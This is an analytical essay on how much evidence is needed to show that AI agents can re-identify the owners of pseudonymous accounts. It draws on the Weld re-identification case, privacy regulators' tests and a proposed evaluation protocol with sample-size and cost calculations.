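A service that scores submissions can keep the answer key secret and return only total scores. It has to limit the number of attempts, because a user who changed one answer at a time and watched the total could work out the key. If the organisers publish a cryptographic hash of the key before the test, they can later prove that they haven't altered it. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. They should add a long random string to the file before computing the hash, so that nobody can test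 guesses about its contents against the hash.

For material as sensitive as the ICML reviews, a trusted third party could run the original code on the data holder's computers and release only the counts. The third party would need fresh ethics approval and would have to access the model through the same software. This would catch scoring mistakes but would still test the same reviewers. To find out whether the result holds for other people, the chairs of another conference could run the published prompts on their own unpublished reviews, with approval from their own ethics board. The two teams would not need to share any reviews. Cost is unlikely to prevent this, since Desai and colleagues put their experiments on human authors at about $2,700, excluding a few runs.

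## Standards of proof for a privacy-risk claim

Long before language models could attempt to identify people, researchers were arguing about how much a successful identification proves. The best-known dispute is about a single hospital record.

### The governor's hospital record

In the 1990s the commission that insured Massachusetts state employees gave researchers hospital data on about 135,000 people, with the names removed. The governor, William Weld, assured the public that this protected patients' privacy. Latanya Sweeney paid $20 for the list of voters in Cambridge, where Weld lived. Both files gave each person's date of birth, sex and ZIP code. Six voters had Weld's date of birth. Three of them were men, and Weld was the only one of the three in his ZIP code. Sweeney used these details to find his hospital record and sent it to his office.

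Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, objects that Weld was unique on the voter list but not necessarily in his ZIP code. The list had 54,805 names, about 55% of Cambridge's population, so the hospital record could have belonged to an unregistered man with the same date of birth. Barth-Jones uses census counts of 150–175 men of Weld's age in the ZIP code to calculate a chance of about 35% that another man shared his birthday, and treats this as the chance that the match was wrong.

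That figure is too high because the calculation includes every man of that age, even the registered voters whom the list had already ruled out. About 35% of the city's adults were not on the list, which would leave roughly 61 men, and the chance that at least one of them had Weld's birthday is 1 − (364/365)^61, or 15%. Even if one did, the record could have been Weld's, so the chance of a wrong match was probably below 10%. But Barth-Jones is right that the voter list could not make the match certain.

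Anyone could check the hospital record that Sweeney identified as Weld's against news reports. Weld had collapsed at a graduation ceremony in May 1996, and newspapers reported which hospital he went to, what tests he had and that he left the next day with a diagnosis of flu. Barth-Jones therefore doesn't dispute that Sweeney found the right record, but he objects to using a famous man's well-publicised hospital stay as evidence that a voter list would expose anyone. By his estimate, at most 29% of Cambridge's residents were at risk from the list, and only if they were also in the hospital data. He also cites a later estimate that date of birth, sex and ZIP code single out 63% of Americans, compared with Sweeney's 87%.

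Sweeney has described the example's purpose more modestly. In Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards*, she says it was the first to show how demographic details could link health data to public information. One confirmed match is enough to show that such a link is possible.

The web is also an incomplete list of people. An agent looking for quietlathe's owner might find only one Melbourne audiologist who turns wood, but there may be another who has no web page. Asking the account's owner can rule this out, but checking that the details fit cannot, because they would fit both people.

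### What older attacks showed

For *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (2011), El Emam, Jonker and colleagues screened about 1,500 articles for cases in which someone had identified the people in data without names. They found 14 such attacks, six of them on health data.

The attackers verified their matches in 11 of the 14 cases, including all six that involved health data. Some asked the person concerned, while others checked with the organisation that held the data. One of the three unverified attacks was Narayanan and Shmatikov's comparison of Netflix and IMDb ratings.

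El Emam and colleagues give three reasons why a good fit is not enough. Several records may fit the same person, a typing error can make the wrong record fit perfectly, and the attacker's background information may be out of date. All three can happen with online accounts. If quietlathe changed jobs last year, her old posts may now fit her successor better.

On average, the attacks identified 26% of records overall and 34% for health data. Only two of the 14 attacks used data de-identified to a recognised standard, and only one of those involved health records. In that study, the attackers correctly identified two of about 15,000 patients, or 0.013%. The data met the US "Safe Harbor" standard, which requires the removal of 18 kinds of identifier, including full dates and five-digit ZIP codes.

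The contrast between 34% and 0.013% suggests that proper de-identification helps a great deal, but the lower figure comes from one study and the higher one depends heavily on the method of averaging. The 34% is almost exactly the unweighted average of the five health studies that reported a total, so an attack that identified 18 of 20 cancer patients counted as much as the Weld case, which the review records as one person in 135,000. Pooling all the records instead gives about 0.3%. Neither average estimates a patient's risk, because Sweeney was looking for one man and did not try to identify the other 134,999 people.

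El Emam and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too thin to show how well de-identification works, but they still recommend that organisations keep using it. In a *Correction* (2015), they disclosed that El Emam had founded the company Privacy Analytics and that all four of them worked as consultants on de-identification, so they have an interest in that advice. This interest matters more for the recommendation than for their counts, which readers can check against the published attacks.

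The 0.013% figure is also weak evidence about the risk for forum posts or interviews, because Safe Harbor works best on tables, where someone can delete the birth-date column, and free text has no columns. A later review, *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, notes that none of the six health attacks involved clinical text.

### The motivated intruder

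Regulators have had to decide how much risk is too much without waiting for better studies. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) tells organisations to imagine a "motivated intruder" before they release data they believe is anonymous. The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* describes the intruder as a reasonably competent person who can use the internet, libraries and public records, and who may question people who know more. The intruder could be a stalker, a journalist or a researcher trying to expose weak anonymisation. The ICO's list of likely sources now includes AI chatbots. For valuable data, organisations should also consider intruders who have specialist skills or are willing to break the law.

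The organisation then judges whether the intruder is likely to succeed. The ICO sets no numerical threshold, but the intruder needs "a degree of certainty" that the information is about one person and not another. An educated guess doesn't count, even if it is correct. By this standard, a model that gives 100 names and gets ten right has identified nobody unless it can distinguish those ten from the rest. This is a good reason to report precision among a model's confident answers.

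The ICO is less strict about its own example, the Netflix study. It presents the study as a successful identification of known users, although Narayanan and Shmatikov could not confirm their two matches. The ICO is reviewing this guidance because the UK changed its data law in June 2025.

### Means "reasonably likely" to be used

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies only to information about people who are identified or identifiable. Under Recital 26, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the law, whether someone is identifiable depends on the "means reasonably likely to be used" to identify them. Relevant factors include cost, time, the technology available and how it is developing. UK law has the same wording.

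The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which represents the EU's data protection authorities, addressed this test in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, published in July 2026. Under the draft, the likelihood of identification must be insignificant but need not be zero. Organisations can normally disregard methods that are impossible, illegal or disproportionately expensive, but they cannot rely on a legal ban if there is evidence of a concrete risk that people will break it. The EDPB also warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated to try to identify people.

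The EU's Court of Justice has settled several points about whose ability to identify a person matters. In *Breyer*, it accepted that someone may be identifiable if the holder of the data can lawfully obtain the missing information from another party. In *OC v Commission*, which concerned a press release, it took account of what investigative journalists could discover, because press releases are meant for journalists.

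The most recent of these cases, the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), concerned an EU body that had passed pseudonymised data about a failed bank's shareholders and creditors to a third party. The EDPB explains that, under the ruling, the same data can be personal for an organisation that can identify people and anonymous for one that can't. The EU body still had to disclose the data's future recipients to the shareholders and creditors, because it could identify them when it collected the data. For a public forum post, the readers whose ability to identify the author matters could include anyone with a web-searching agent.

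The EU test also sets a standard for accuracy. The EDPB describes someone who infers the salaries of everyone in a large organisation and gets one right, but cannot tell which. This doesn't count as identification. A method can still be effective if it succeeds against only one person in the data, provided the attacker can be confident enough about that person.

The EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the time and money that identification takes. Lermen and colleagues measured a cost of $1–4 per profile, which is direct evidence of this and remains useful even if their figures overstate recall for ordinary users.

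The legal definition of personal data may change. Stalla Bourdillon's *Deja vu in data protection* quotes a European Commission proposal under which information would not become personal for one organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the people in it. The EDPB currently takes nearly the opposite view of data that an organisation is likely to pass on.

Both regulators treat people as identifiable if someone can single them out, even without learning their name, so posts under a lasting username may be personal data before anyone runs a model on them. Neither test measures how often a model can name the people behind such accounts, which requires an experiment.

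### A protocol for testing the claim

The following steps would produce much stronger evidence than any of the 2026 studies about the owners of pseudonymous accounts.

1. Fix the claim in writing before the test, including the population, tools, candidates and number of attempts. Use a separate pilot group to choose the confidence score above which an answer counts, then leave it unchanged.
2. Draw accounts at random from low, medium and high activity levels and invite their owners by private message. Leave out anyone who has publicly linked the account to their name. Report how many people decline, and compare their public posts with the volunteers' posts, because people who agree may be unusually open. Use only posts written before the invitation.
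3. Confirm identities in confidence. Volunteers reply from the account to show that they control it, then prove their name to someone outside the testing team. That person keeps the sealed answer key and tells the testers only whether each answer was right.
4. Add no-match queries from people who have confirmed that they are not among the candidates.
5. Run the memory and lookup checks. Repeat the test without web search, ask the model how familiar it is with each name and username, and look through saved search results for any page that links the two.
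6. Give the same accounts to trained investigators and to a simple search script, with the same candidates and a fixed time limit.
7. Report right names, wrong names, abstentions and refusals for each activity level, with confidence intervals. Then weight the results to match the forum.

Before volunteers agree to take part, researchers should tell them that a company's model will process their posts and that they can withdraw. Afterwards, researchers should tell them what the model found, so they can delete revealing posts.

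### A worked design

Suppose a team wants to test whether an agent can name the people behind accounts on a large forum. The agent can search the web, but for each account it must either name nobody or choose someone from a list of 100,000 people with public professional profiles. The team also wants to show that the agent names somebody for no more than 0.1% of accounts whose owners are not on the list.

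By the rule of three, 3,000 no-match queries without a false name would be enough. But good systems often fail a test that allows no mistakes. An agent that gives a false name in 0.02% of such queries, a fifth of the allowed rate, would still have a 45% chance of making at least one mistake in 3,000 queries, though a larger test can allow a few mistakes.

| False names allowed | No-match queries needed to bound the rate at 0.1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.02% |
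|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 75% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 87% |
| 3 | 7,760 | 93% |

The team chooses a test with 7,760 no-match queries and allows up to three mistakes. It recruits 1,200 account owners who are on the list, 400 from each activity level, and tests each of their accounts twice, once with the full list and once with the owner's profile removed. The second run is a no-match query, so these accounts supply 1,200 of the 7,760 and the team needs 6,560 more.

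Accounts with no correct match can come from volunteers who are not on the list. If one forum user in ten is on it, finding 1,200 who are will also turn up about 10,800 who aren't. These volunteers don't have to reveal their names, because they can search the list themselves to confirm their absence. Testing the same 1,200 accounts against several different lists would be cheaper but would give less assurance, because the calculation assumes independent queries and an account that misleads the agent once may mislead it every time.

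Suppose the test gives these results.

| Posts in the past year | Share of the forum's accounts | Right names, out of 400 | Recall (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–50 | 80% | 12 | 3% (2–5%) |
| 51–500 | 15% | 60 | 15% (12–19%) |
| More than 500 | 5% | 140 | 35% (30–40%) |

The agent named 212 of the 1,200 volunteers, or 18%, but two-thirds of the volunteers came from the busiest 20% of accounts. Weighting each group by its real share of the forum lowers recall to 6.4%, with a confidence interval of about 5–8%. This estimate applies to people who would agree to take part, so the comparison with those who declined still matters.

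The team can now estimate precision for different uses. Suppose the agent named the wrong person for 0.5% of the volunteers on the list and wrongly named someone for 0.1% of everyone else, the most the limit allows. If one account owner in ten is on the list, 82% of the names it gives would be correct. If only one in 100 is on it, 38% would be. A limit of 0.1% is strict enough for someone with good reason to think the owner is on the list, but not for someone searching a whole forum at random.

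Recruitment would be the main expense, at about $155,000 to pay all 7,760 participants $20 each. At $1–4 a run, the main test would cost about $9,000–36,000, and repeating the 1,200 accounts without web search would add at most $4,800. Giving investigators an hour on each of 300 accounts would cost $9,000 at $30 an hour. A team with less money could use 300 no-match queries and, if none produced a false name, claim only that the false-name rate is below 1%.

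### How the 2026 studies compare

The table shows which of the protocol's requirements each of the main studies met. "Partly" means the study met the requirement in some of its tests or measured something close to it.

| Requirement | Lermen and colleagues | Li | Desai and colleagues | Ko and colleagues | Wen and Li |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who had not published the link | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
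| Correct answers known independently | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| No-match queries | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Published link ruled out | Partly | Probably | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Memory of the person measured | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Compared with investigators or a search engine | No | No | No | No | No |
| Results by activity or a similar measure | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |

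Intervals are not in the table because readers can usually calculate them from the published counts.

Desai and colleagues meet the most requirements, but the reviewers had no pseudonymous accounts, and the Reddit test asked for usernames instead of names.

Only Lermen and colleagues ran a substantial number of no-match queries. Their 5,000 queries appear to be enough to put an upper bound of 0.1% on the rate of false names, but only at a score threshold where recall was about 9%. The test also only linked two halves of Reddit accounts, without naming anyone.

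None of the five papers compared a model with human investigators or a plain search engine on the same identification task. This gap is the easiest to fill because a team could add investigators to an existing test without recruiting new account owners.

### How much proof each decision needs

Few decisions require the whole protocol. The right amount of proof depends on what someone will do with the result and what happens if it is wrong.

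Warning users requires the least evidence. If a model has correctly named one person whose link to a text was never public, similar people have reason to be careful. The ICML result is far more than enough to warn researchers that signing a review "anonymous" may not hide them. A warning should say who is at risk and how. Telling everyone on Reddit that a model can name them would go beyond the evidence and might frighten people away from forums where they seek help.

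Someone who wants to release a dataset should have to meet a higher standard, because they cannot take it back. The EDPB treats a dataset as anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant for every person in it, so one confirmed identification is enough to show that a dataset isn't anonymous. Failing to identify anyone is much weaker evidence that it is. If ten of 1,250 interviewees are identifiable and the publisher tests a random 300, there is a 6% chance that the sample will include none of the ten. The publisher should therefore test every record with the strongest agent available and leave a safety margin for better models.

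Estimating how many people are exposed requires nearly the whole protocol, including a random sample, confirmed identities and results weighted by activity. It also requires no-match queries if the estimate is to show how many bystanders the model would wrongly identify. No 2026 study supports such an estimate for the owners of pseudonymous accounts. Averaging the studies wouldn't help, for the same reason that the health attacks can yield 34% or 0.3%.

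The case for regulating a model depends instead on whether the rule would reduce the harm. The comparison with a search engine matters most here, because restricting a model does little good if people can do the same thing without it. A regulator also needs to know whether the proposed safeguard works. Wen and Li provide some evidence that instructing models to protect privacy does, since it reduced average accuracy on 143 interviews from 75% to 22%.

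But a rule for hosted models won't stop someone who runs an open-weight model without that instruction. Two of the five best configurations in Wen and Li's main test used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash. But on the ICML reviews, the only open-weight model that Desai and colleagues tried was right 5.4% of the time, compared with 55.5% for Fable 5.2. For now, safeguards on hosted models might therefore protect reviewers more than they protect people whom an agent can find by searching the web.

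### The cost of waiting

Critics could fairly object that strict proof takes too long. Recruiting thousands of volunteers might take a year, while accuracy on Reddit comments nearly doubled between two models released 48 days apart. A stalker can use a model without statistical proof that it works, and can try again with each new one. The delay would harm the people with the most to lose, such as someone hiding from a violent former partner.

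The argument for early warnings is strong, and the Weld case supports it. Sweeney's work helped persuade the US health department to restrict dates and ZIP codes in health data, under rules that took effect in 2003. Barth-Jones rejects the usual account of the case but thinks those rules greatly reduced the risk of re-identification. Waiting for a complete register of Cambridge's population would have left patients exposed for longer.

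One verified case of re-identification was a good reason to warn patients and start writing rules, but it could not show what share of patients was at risk. When the US Department of Health and Human Services proposed the rules in 1999, it wrote that date of birth and a nine-digit ZIP code were enough to identify 97% of the Cambridge residents in a database "with certainty". The voter list behind that figure left out nearly half the city, so it could not support the claim.

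Researchers can also shorten the wait if volunteers agree to stay on, because recruitment is the slow and expensive part of the protocol and would only have to be done once. When a new model comes out, the team can collect the volunteers' latest posts and repeat the main test for about $9,000–36,000.
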